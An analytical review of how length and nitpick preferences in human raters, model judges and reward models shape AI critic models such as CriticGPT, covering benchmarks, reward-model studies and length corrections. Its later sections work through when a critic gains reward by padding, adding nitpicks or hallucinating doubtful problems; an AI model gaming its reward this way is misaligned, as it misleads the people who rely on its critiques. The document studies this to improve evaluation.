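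The table above overstates the value of long lists by giving every claim the same chance of finding the bug. If a critic lists its best guesses first, its later claims are less likely to find it. If the chance of a hit halves with each claim, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, two claims find the bug 28% of the time and five claims find it only 34% of the time. The chance of at least one nitpick still rises from 51% to 83%. Under these assumptions, most of the extra claims are padding. A rater who looked only at the reference bug would have little reason to reward them, though a rater impressed by the list itself still would.

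### Ratings without a reference bug

The contractors agreed more about whether a critique included the reference bug than about any other attribute, such as whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Agreement was especially low for ordinary ChatGPT answers that had received low ratings and had no carefully written bug description, and significantly higher for planted bugs.

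To measure agreement, McAleese and colleagues took pairs of critiques that two contractors had rated and checked whether both preferred the same one, settling ties at random. Settling ties this way makes agreement look somewhat lower than it was, since two contractors who both think the critiques are equally good will match only half the time. But it doesn't obviously explain why agreement was so much higher with planted bugs.

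Low agreement matters for padding because, as with the NeurIPS raters, a shared preference for length remains after random disagreements average out over many ratings. Even a mild preference should influence the reward model most where contractors agree least about substance. McAleese and colleagues don't show that their contractors preferred length, but that possibility is another reason to expect more trouble from ordinary answers than from tampered ones.

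In another experiment without a reference bug, researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors rated "flawless" answers a second time without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

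Most of that difference may come from real faults that the first rater missed. But the two groups of answers weren't alike, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had criticized. The contractors also had no independent way to check whether the critic was right. OpenAI admits that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem, so an unknown share of the 24% could reflect contractors accepting false criticisms.

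McAleese and colleagues ran one test in which they knew the right answer and the contractors didn't. They paired solutions to hard programming-competition problems, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the one that worked without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't help significantly. The critic apparently couldn't find the bugs in these solutions, so the result reflects its ability more than its style. Still, the contractors' preference for model critiques on everyday code doesn't mean that such critiques help people judge harder code.

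### Length and bugs found were never separated

None of these results proves that the contractors liked nitpicks or that the instruction to favour concise critiques worked. The contractors may have disliked nitpicks but tolerated them when a critique also found a bug. Either conclusion would require an analysis of how length affects the overall score when two critiques find the same bugs, which McAleese and colleagues don't report.

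OpenAI probably had the data to test whether raters favored length itself. Each critique had a score for the reference bug, missed problems, nitpicks, fake problems and overall quality, and anyone with the texts could count the words and comments. One test would take only pairs in which both critiques clearly found the reference bug and neither missed anything severe, and check whether the longer critique won more than half the time. If it did, repeating the test on pairs with equal numbers of comments could show whether contractors were responding to the number of words or the number of claims. The critiques would still differ in other ways, so this would be less clean than the NeurIPS trial, but it would be far more informative than an overall preference rate. OpenAI has not released the dataset, so outsiders can't run the test.

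The critiques the contractors compared are also a poor test of brevity. The standard version of CriticGPT used a search step that deliberately favoured critiques with more comments, four on average, so its critiques were longer than the trained model would have written without that step. We also can't infer from the token counts in the training data how long the critiques in the 62.8% comparison were.

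### Later ratings of AI critiques

No later published study seems to have held the length or number of claims in a trained critic's output fixed while people rated it. The AAAI-26 survey covers a prompted system, not a trained critic. The closest thing to a careful follow-up is probably *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which also used prompted models but had experts check each criticism separately.

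Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had any significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Some papers had two raters, so there were 3,868 ratings in total, which took roughly seven minutes each. At that rate, checking four critiques with four comments each would take nearly two hours, so it would be surprising if many raters of critic models were this thorough.

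Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, whereas the human reviews averaged 8.8. Under this limit, GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more significant than those of the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper, with a mean of 1.61 against 1.39. A smaller share of GPT-5.2's criticisms was correct (86.2% against 92.3%), but a larger share was correct, highly significant and well supported (60.0% against 48.2%). The scientists still complained that AI reviewers were overly critical of minor issues.

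GPT-5.2 had a larger share of good criticisms than the best human reviewer, but the scientists judged its review as a whole to be at least as good on only 48.6% of papers. They gave about twice as many fully positive ratings to the best human reviewer's criticisms (544 against 259). Raters who have checked every claim can still reasonably prefer the longer review if it contains more real findings. The AI also faced a hard comparison, because the scientists had picked the best of up to three human reviewers.

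Among the human reviews, those the scientists rated best contained 37% more criticisms than those they rated worst. Their criticisms were also better, with 48% fully positive compared with 29% in the worst-rated reviews, so this study can't separate length from quality either. A few very long reviews, the longest with 72 criticisms, may account for some of the difference in length.

These experts had trouble agreeing on what mattered, as OpenAI's contractors did. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time but on its significance only 59.9% of the time. The first figure overstates their agreement, because most criticisms were correct and two raters who each said "correct" most of the time would often agree by chance. On Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, the scientists scored only 0.28 for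 correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer a different measure that is better suited to lopsided data, on which the scores were 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. By that measure, the scientists agreed fairly well on whether a criticism was correct but much less well on whether it was a nitpick. Critic trainers who want raters to penalise nitpicks are therefore relying on a judgement about which even specialists often disagree.

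OpenAI has since changed what it measures. In the human evaluation of its later code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues report incorrect comments, high-impact comments and the number of comments per code change separately, so a reviewer that finds one more serious bug by adding five bad comments no longer looks like a clear improvement. Given a default prompt and only the changed lines, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. Comments from the version OpenAI trained for code review were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Trębacz and colleagues also measure how often programmers act on the comments. Inside OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of them.

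## When a language model scores the critique

The scientists who checked AI reviews of *Nature* papers spent about seven minutes on each criticism. A language model can score a whole critique in seconds, so researchers who compare many critics often use a model judge, and some developers train critics on its preferences. The evidence is split on whether model judges share people's preference for padded reviews. Critics that wrote longer critiques scored higher on one benchmark, but length made almost no difference on another.

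### Scoring with and without a reference critique

In the simplest set-up, the judge reads a question, an answer and a critique, then scores the critique. To tell whether the critique is right, the judge has to find the answer's faults itself, which is the hard task the critic was meant to take over. A judge that can't do this can only score the critique on its style.

Researchers can make the job easier by adding a reference critique that they trust and fixing its score in advance. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MM-CRITIC*, a benchmark of questions that involve pictures, do it like this:

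1. GPT-4o receives the question, a model's answer, the correct answer and a checklist of criteria. It writes the reference critique, which counts as an 8 out of 10.
2. The critic under test writes its own critique without seeing the correct answer.
3. GPT-4.1, the judge, reads the question, the answer and both critiques. It first writes a comparison and then gives the critic's critique a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The prompt allows a score above 8 if the critique is better than the reference.

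The critic's final score is its average over all the answers.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, a benchmark of text-only tasks, also fix the reference at 8, and they measured how much it helps. They had three people rate a set of critiques, then checked how closely each judge's scores matched the human ranking:

| Judge | Rank correlation with a reference | Rank correlation without |
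|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The average human rater reached 0.79. The reference helped three of the judges a lot, but GPT-3.5-turbo was apparently too weak to use it.

A reference mainly helps the judge notice what a critique has left out. In one example from Lan and colleagues, a user asks what music from the 1920s is worth hearing, and the answer suggests "In the Mood" and "King of the Jazz Band". The reference points out that the first dates from 1939 and that the second isn't a recognisable song title. The critique by Qwen-72B-Chat was more than twice as long, but it accepted both titles, asked for more background about them and suggested adding further examples. GPT-4, which was given the reference, rightly gave this padded critique a 2.

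In another example, a user asks for a recipe for Koldskål, a cold Danish buttermilk dessert, and the answer lists chopped vegetables over and over. The whole critique reads "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." GPT-4 gave it an 8 and called it succinct when scoring without a reference, but gave it a 2 and called it extremely brief when scoring with one. The 2 is closer to what the critique deserves, because the critique explains nothing. However, the reference is wordy. It uses four numbered headings for about three faults, with the first two both covering ingredients that belong to another dish and the last two both covering repetition. A judge that compares critiques with a reference like this will tend to favor the same style.

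References, like OpenAI's reference bugs, are much less useful for judging extra claims, which the judge still has to check one by one. The rule about scores above 8 makes this worse, because a critique that already covers everything in the reference needs something more to score a 9, and extra detail is the easiest thing to add. The judge's prompt in MM-CRITIC doesn't define what makes a critique better, and it doesn't mention nitpicks, false claims or length.

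### Longer critiques scored higher on MM-CRITIC

Zeng and colleagues collected 4,471 answers to more than 500 kinds of task, from perception and planning to mathematics and coding, and tested 18 models as critics. Each critic had to say whether an answer was correct and write a critique explaining why. They measured the accuracy of each critic's verdicts, which doesn't require a judge, and the judge's average score for its critiques.

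The two results often come apart. Seven of the critics had almost the same accuracy but very different critique scores:

| Critic | Accuracy of verdicts | Critique score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.829 | 8.216 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.831 | 8.099 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.830 | 7.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.830 | 7.503 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.834 | 6.911 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.821 | 6.580 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.818 | 6.474 |

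The clearest comparison is between the two Qwen models, which belong to the same series and have 32B and 72B parameters. Larger models in a series usually did better on this benchmark, but here the 32B model scored 1.3 points higher. The appendix gives slightly different scores for the 72B model, but the 32B model is still ahead by about a point or more on each of the benchmark's four parts.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to length. They noticed that scores rose with a model's average critique length, and that no model averaging below 1,000 scored above 8. They don't say whether they counted characters, words or tokens. Characters seem most likely, because the one Qwen2.5-VL-32B critique they reproduce is about 1,600 characters, or 265 words, long. If so, the threshold is only about 165 words. It is also based on very few models, since only three of the 18 averaged above 8 over the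 whole benchmark, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.514.

That critique from Qwen2.5-VL-32B is a good example of padding. The task was to look at a picture of the Ferrari logo and give the brand's name, written without spaces, and its country of origin. The answer being critiqued was "Red Bull", from Austria. The reference critique takes about 140 words to say that the brand and country are wrong and that the name contains a space. The Qwen critique makes the same complaints under five numbered headings. It says several times that the logo isn't Red Bull's and mentions the space in two consecutive sections. It also notes the letters "SF" on the logo, which are relevant evidence but not another fault.

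GPT-4.1 gave the critique a 9. Its explanation rated the critique marginally better than the reference for its "more granular stepwise reasoning" and described it as concise. So the judge gave extra credit for almost twice as many words about the same faults. Zeng and colleagues picked this single case to illustrate the bias, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

In their next example, by contrast, GPT-4.1 gave a 9 to a critique by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and praised it for being more focused and concise than the reference. But the two critiques disagree about the code. The reference treats it as failing to run, while Claude's critique says that it runs but produces the wrong format. The judge favored Claude's critique without mentioning the disagreement, and wrote that both critiques broadly cover the necessary points. Even with a reference, the judge didn't determine which was right about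 the code.

The equal accuracy of the two Qwen models doesn't prove that their critiques were equally good. A critic can correctly say that an answer is wrong but give the wrong reason or miss some of the faults. The 32B model may have explained its judgments better, in which case its critiques deserved a higher score and some of their extra length was useful.

Zeng and colleagues also tested five critics on part of the benchmark using other models to supply the references and judge the critiques. Neither Qwen model was included. With references from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the critics ranked in the same order. When Claude Sonnet 4 also replaced GPT-4.1 as judge, only o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. This could mean that the scores reflect real quality, or that the judges favor the same style. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, no critic averaged above 8, so whether a critic passes that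 threshold depends on the judge as well as on the length of the critiques.

### Length hardly mattered on CriticEval

Lan and colleagues tested 35 models on nine tasks, including translation, summarising, general chat, mathematics and coding, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. They plotted each model's average score against the average number of unique tokens in its output and found almost no relationship. They attribute this to the references, which they describe as concise and precise.

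GPT-4-turbo drafted these references, using the correct answers for mathematics and coding, and human annotators then reviewed and revised the drafts. The average revision rate for critiques of a single answer was about 25%, so most of the wording is probably still GPT-4-turbo's. Lan and colleagues chose this method partly because annotators who wrote critiques unaided missed some serious faults. They admit that the drafts will have influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks.

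Lan and colleagues did not repeat the length analysis without references. Removing the references made GPT-4-turbo agree less with people, but we don't know whether it also made the model favour long critiques more. The references may have limited that preference, but this experiment can't confirm it.

Counting unique tokens also misses padding that repeats the same words. A critique that makes every point twice in the same words is twice as long but has no more unique tokens. The filler in the NeurIPS trial was mostly repetition, so it would have looked much smaller by this count than it did to a reader. The count is better at detecting new complaints, since these usually add new words. The flat plot is therefore better evidence that the judge didn't reward extra claims than that it didn't reward repetition.

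Lan and colleagues also had annotators sort the failures in the critics' output. Missing an error was the most common failure in critiques of a single answer. Critiques that missed errors, lacked good suggestions or contained mistakes usually got lower scores. The list of failures also includes repetitive, irrelevant or needlessly complex critiques, but Lan and colleagues don't say that these usually scored lower. Perhaps the judge neither rewarded nor punished padding. That would be better than a preference for length, but a critic could then add any number of nitpicks without lowering its score, and one of them might match the reference.

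There is some evidence that critiques with higher scores on this benchmark lead to better revisions. Lan and colleagues had Llama2-70B-Chat revise answers to mathematics and coding problems using critiques. It produced a correct revision 5% of the time with its own critiques, 12% with higher-scoring ones from InternLM2-20B-Chat, and 42% with the reference critiques. The last figure may overstate the quality of the reference critiques, because a critique drafted with access to the correct answer can guide the revision towards it, even without quoting it.

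### Why the two benchmarks might disagree

The two benchmarks differ in several ways, so it's hard to say which difference matters. The references are an obvious candidate. People revised the ones in CriticEval, while GPT-4o wrote the ones in MM-CRITIC from a prompt that asked for "detailed, point-by-point feedback", so the MM-CRITIC references may have led the judge to expect detail.

The range of scores may matter too. On CriticEval, even GPT-4-turbo averaged slightly below 8, and most critics were well below it. Their scores probably depended mostly on how many of the reference's faults they found. On MM-CRITIC, three critics averaged above 8, and in that range the judge has to decide what makes a critique better than the reference. I suspect length counts for more there, but this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model both scored below 8 and still differed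 by more than half a point.

Pictures may also contribute, because a judge that can't read a picture well may rely more on the text of the critique. The judges were also different models, both now old, so neither result necessarily holds for a current one.

Both results are also correlations across models, in which each critic contributes one average score and one average length. Suppose the judge's score depends on a critique's real quality and, separately, on its length. Then, roughly:

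slope of score against length = β + α × γ

Here β is how many points the judge adds for 100 extra words of no value, α is how many it adds for one unit of real quality, and γ is how much real quality changes from one critic to another per 100 extra words. The plots show the whole sum, but only β is length bias.

A plot can therefore rise, as MM-CRITIC's does, even if the judge has no length bias. If β is 0, α is 1 and the critics that write more are also better, with γ at 0.3, the slope is 0.3. The plot can also be flat when the judge is biased. If the judge adds 0.3 points for every 100 empty words, but the wordier critics are worse, with γ at −0.3, the slope is 0. Something like this could have happened on CriticEval, which included many small models. The Qwen critique about 1920s music shows that a weak critic can be wordy. Neither team reports γ, so we can't calculate β for either benchmark.

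An experimenter could avoid this problem by changing only the critique. They could reword one copy of a critique to twice its length, add five nitpicks to a second copy and add five false claims to a third, then have the judge score the original and the three copies with and without a reference. Neither benchmark includes such a test. It would take little human work, since people would only need to check that the added nitpicks are minor and the added claims are false.

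### Judges that prefer the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues did separate length from content, though for answers rather than critiques. In April 2026 they reported on model judges that compare two answers to a question about a picture. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair, and the judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it makes the same choice. They define length bias as a difference between two accuracies:

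length bias = accuracy when people preferred the longer answer − accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer

A judge that always picks the longer answer is right every time in the first group and never in the second, so its length bias is 100 points. A judge that picks at random is right 50% of the time in both groups and has a length bias of 0, so a low length bias doesn't mean a judge is accurate. Length bias is also calculated as if people's choices were correct. If the people who labelled the pairs preferred longer answers, as the NeurIPS raters did, a judge that matched their choices would look unbiased.

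Informativeness bias works the same way, except that it splits the pairs by whether people preferred the more informative (more helpful and detailed) answer. GPT-4o decided which answer was more informative without seeing the picture. These are the results for GPT-4o as judge on one of the two benchmarks, in percent for accuracy and percentage points for bias:

| How GPT-4o judged | Accuracy, more informative answer preferred | Accuracy, less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
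|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question, picture and two answers | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| With its own answer as a reference | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| With a corrected merger of the two answers as a reference | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 20.3 |

When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o picked the more informative one almost three-quarters of the time. Such pairs may just be harder, but Zou and colleagues found that judges often answered the question correctly themselves and still chose an answer that contradicted their own. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only one point on this benchmark and three on the other.

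Zou and colleagues then kept only pairs of similar length. The informativeness bias of the four judges they report fell but still ranged from 26 to 45.5 points. So these judges favored answers with more information even when the answers weren't longer. If the same holds for critiques, a length penalty won't be enough, because a critic could still raise its score by fitting more claims into the same number of words.

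The bias may not hold for critiques, or could be much weaker, because the criticised answer takes the place of the picture. That answer is often plain text, which language models read better than pictures. A prompt that asks a model to judge a critique may also make it less likely to accept the claims it reads.

The rows with references are more relevant to how researchers score critiques. GPT-4o's length bias fell by about half when the model wrote its own answer first, which fits the claim by Lan and colleagues that references help. But overall accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 65.1%, because judges began to reject correct details that their own answers had left out. In one example, the judge rejected a good answer because it mentioned where a sign stood. The equivalent mistake in scoring critiques would be to mark down a critic for finding a real fault that the reference missed.

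Zou and colleagues propose a remedy that avoids much of this. The judge first corrects both answers against the picture and merges them into one reference. It then compares the original answers with that reference, so it can check every detail in either one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%, but roughly doubled the computing time per comparison (measured on a smaller judge). GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer.

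GPT-4o's original 66.5% accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs, because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of them. With an even split, its accuracy would fall to about 56%, barely better than chance. If a judge has the same weakness with critiques, a developer who tests it before training will see an accuracy near 66.5%. A critic that learns to add plausible but worthless claims will then produce more of the comparisons that the judge gets wrong.

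## How a preference for length passes from the reward model into the critic

Raters' preference for length reaches a critic through the reward model. Even a mild preference can become stronger in the process if length is easier for the reward model to detect than correctness.

Studies of chat models document each step of this process, but the evidence for critics is thinner and more mixed. CriticGPT makes fewer comments than ChatGPT, while a team at Alibaba found that another model learned to list far too many criticisms.

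### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two texts into the chance that a rater prefers one of them. For critiques A and B with scores r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the reward model gives two critiques equal scores, it predicts that a rater has a 50% chance of preferring each one. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring critique's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Developers train the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

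Suppose raters preferred the longer critique in 60% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only length would fit these choices best by scoring the longer critique ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. The raters may have had a good reason, such as the longer critiques finding more bugs. Even then, the reward model will learn to reward length if it can't distinguish real bugs from invented ones. If it can, it could reward the real bugs instead and give length little or no weight.

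A lead of 0.4 points is modest, but in this example the scores differ only because of length. A reward model's scores can therefore follow length very closely even if raters only slightly preferred longer critiques.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found something similar in chat models. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, then trained a 7B Llama model against each reward model. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to questions, and Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply to each message.

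| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference for longer answers was weakest in WebGPT, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores followed length most closely. It predicted the raters' choices only 61.5% of the time, so it hadn't learned much besides length. Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual training pairs and found that the reward models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When the models confidently picked one answer, it was usually the longer one, whether the choice was right or wrong.

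To get the last row, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so almost all of the reward gain from training came from longer answers. Length seems to matter less on Stack, but answers there were already close to the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow.

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a longer target length. On WebGPT, the resulting answers beat the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did about as well as the reward model. Language models judged these comparisons in place of raters and may have had a length bias themselves. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest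 of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training.

Critiques may be at least as vulnerable as chat answers, since OpenAI's contractors often disagreed about which critique of ordinary code was better.

### Newer reward models don't all favour length

Length bias has persisted in models newer than those of 2023. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then showed both versions to reward models, model judges and people. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. People tended to like the lists too. Critiques are usually written as lists, so a developer who compares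 a list with a paragraph may mostly be measuring a preference for the format.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring the effect of the number of claims. They paired an answer that made a few specific claims with one that made many vague ones, such as a list of broad statements that exercise is good for you. The reward models' choices differed from the majority choice of three human raters on more than half of these pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalized in training data because they are hard to prove false. The same could be true of a critique that mentions "potential performance issues" without saying where they are.

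Across the five features tested, the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. These people saw both versions, unlike the raters in the NeurIPS trial, which may explain why the results differ. The human data covers only 100 pairs for each feature.

Some recent reward models are instead biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or expanded to almost three times the length. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but often picked it when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected, so a short wrong answer could score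 higher than a long correct one.

Even so, a training run can make answers much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. With a method that rescales the reward to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

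### Taking length out of the reward

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested one on a 3B Llama model:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

They trained the model with the penalty weight λ set to 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less predictive of whether its answers were right. Training with λ at 0 caused none of this damage, so the penalty was the cause.

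Lamparth and colleagues suspect that hedging is among the first things a length penalty removes, and reward models already score it lower. In the tests in *One Bias After Another*, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. A length penalty could make critiques less honest as well as shorter. For example, a critic might shorten "This may fail if the library can return an empty result", which shows the reader what to check, to "This fails on empty results", which is false if the library never returns one.

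A fixed penalty also assumes that each extra token earns the same bonus. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a small network work out the shape of the bonus instead:

1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up whatever length bias the data contain.
2. They train a small network that sees only the length of each answer and tries to predict the reward model's score. Whatever it can predict must be related to length.
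3. They resume training the reward model with two aims, to predict the raters' choices and to make its scores as unrelated as possible to the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps, so that the small network can find any length bias that remains.

In their data, raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs. The corrected reward model did worse on these pairs and better on the rest, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that this isn't a real loss, because a model that ranked answers by length alone would be 58% accurate. Chat models trained with the corrected scores wrote less and won more often in comparisons that adjust for length.

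The small network also showed that the bonus for length rose steeply among short answers, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. If reward models for critiques behave similarly, padding a two-sentence critique would raise its score much more than padding a page-long one.

*One Bias After Another* removes length from inside the reward model, without retraining it. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The method works like this:

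1. The researchers run pairs of correct answers to the same question through the reward model, one concise and one wordy, and record the list of numbers for each.
2. They average the lists for the wordy answers, average those for the concise ones, and subtract. The result is a direction in which texts move as they get wordier.
3. For each new text, they remove the part of its list that lies along this direction and let the reward model compute the score from what is left.

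The researchers report that this narrowed the gap between concise and wordy answers, both for the older model, which had rewarded length, and for the newer ones, which had penalised it. Accuracy on a general benchmark didn't drop significantly.

This approach looks promising for critiques because developers can control what it removes by choosing the pairs. They could use pairs that make exactly the same claims, one in twice as many words, so that the direction captures wordiness and not the number of findings. The second method doesn't allow this control because its small network takes only the length as input. The network can't distinguish a critique that is longer because it describes a third real bug from an equally long one that repeats itself, and only the raters' choices can restore the credit for the bug.

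Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method from *One Bias After Another* and an older correction that estimates the typical score for each length. They used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers. The first method gave better results with four of five reward models and worse results with the fifth. The older correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it left three of the five reward models with a stronger correlation than before on one benchmark, now in favour of short answers. This same-prompt correlation is more relevant to training critics, because the critiques compared in training all concern the same answer.

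Adding training data is another option. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to existing preference data in which the exaggerated answer was labelled worse. Retraining on the larger set cut the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The improvement is small, and the method requires someone to identify the bias first.

### When one more claim pays

A simple illustration shows how even a small bonus for length can change what a critic reports. Suppose the reward model adds a points for a true claim and subtracts b points for a false one. The length of any claim, true or false, adds c points. If a critic thinks of a further claim that has a chance p of being true, including it changes the expected reward by:

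p × a − (1 − p) × b + c

The claim therefore pays whenever:

p > (b − c) / (a + b)

With a and b both at 1 and no bonus for length, the threshold is 0.5, so the critic should make a claim if it is more likely true than false. If c is 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.3. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a bonus of 0.4 means that the longer of two otherwise equal critiques wins 60% of the time, which is about as strong as the preferences in the real datasets above. (The pairs in those datasets usually differ by more than one claim's worth of text, so the bonus per claim might well be smaller.)

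Now suppose raters notice only half of the false claims, and the rest earn nothing. The average penalty b falls to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.1/1.5, or about 0.07. Reporting a problem then raises the critic's expected reward even if the critic estimates only a one in ten chance that the problem is real.

To see what this does to a whole critique, imagine a critic that has thought of eight possible faults, with chances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 of being real. A true claim is always worth 1 point:

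| Reward for length (c) | Penalty for a false claim (b) | Threshold | Claims made | Expected true claims | Expected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

The length bonus alone doubles the number of claims and more than triples the number of false ones. Laxer checking then adds about half a true claim and two and a half false ones. In the first row, where the reward model is overcorrected, the critic omits a fault that is probably real because mentioning it adds length.

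Assuming that unnoticed false claims score nothing is generous to the raters, because a rater who doesn't realise that a claim is false will probably treat it as a real finding. If half of the false claims gain 1 point and the other half lose 1, b is 0, and adding any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score, even without a bonus for length.

A nitpick that is worth nothing by itself still earns c, so adding one safely raises the critic's score whenever c is positive. With c at 0.4 and raters who catch every false claim, a nitpick earns 0.4 points, while a claim with a 30% chance of being true earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0. A critic with room for only one should choose the nitpick. But if half of the false claims pass as true, the doubtful claim earns an average of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 points and is the better choice. So a critic trained on the preferences of raters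 who like length should learn to add nitpicks if those raters check carefully, and to hallucinate problems if they don't. Repeating an earlier point is as safe as a nitpick, as long as the reward model doesn't penalise repetition.

In real training, the bonus for length probably shrinks as a critique grows, as Zhao and colleagues found for chat answers. Developers also usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which discourages any change in style. When Singhal and colleagues tripled this penalty on WebGPT, answers after training averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, still longer than the original model's 100. These shorter answers lost slightly more often than they won against answers from ordinary training.

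### Why CriticGPT made fewer claims

The published results suggest that OpenAI's reward model did not give a large bonus for length, since such a bonus should have trained CriticGPT to write longer lists of complaints. McAleese and colleagues describe the critic trained by reinforcement learning, without the later search step, as more conservative than ChatGPT. A larger share of its claims was correct, but it found fewer of the real faults. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

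The number of comments is consistent with this. OpenAI ran its search on both models and chose critiques of four lengths, from fairly short to fairly long compared with each model's other attempts. CriticGPT's critiques had 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlighted passages on average, and ChatGPT's had 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each highlight is a quotation from the answer with a comment attached, so the number of highlights is a rough count of claims, but it doesn't show how many words CriticGPT used for each.

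OpenAI's instruction to favour concise critiques without nitpicks may be part of the reason. In the formula, it would lower c and might give nitpicks a negative value.

The planted bugs probably helped too. Contractors knew the code they had edited, which should have raised b. Their gold critiques were short and probably ranked near the top, which could have made c negative.

A known bug also changes the value of a true claim, in two opposite ways. Before the critic has found the planted bug, each new claim could earn a large reward. If finding the bug earns 3 points and a false claim loses 1, then without a length bonus a claim raises the expected score whenever it is more than 25% likely to be right, which encourages guessing. Once the critic is fairly sure it has found the bug, further true claims earn much less. At 0.2 points each, they would raise the expected score only if they were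 more than 83% likely to be true. CriticGPT's caution suggests that the second effect was stronger, or that something else outweighed the first.

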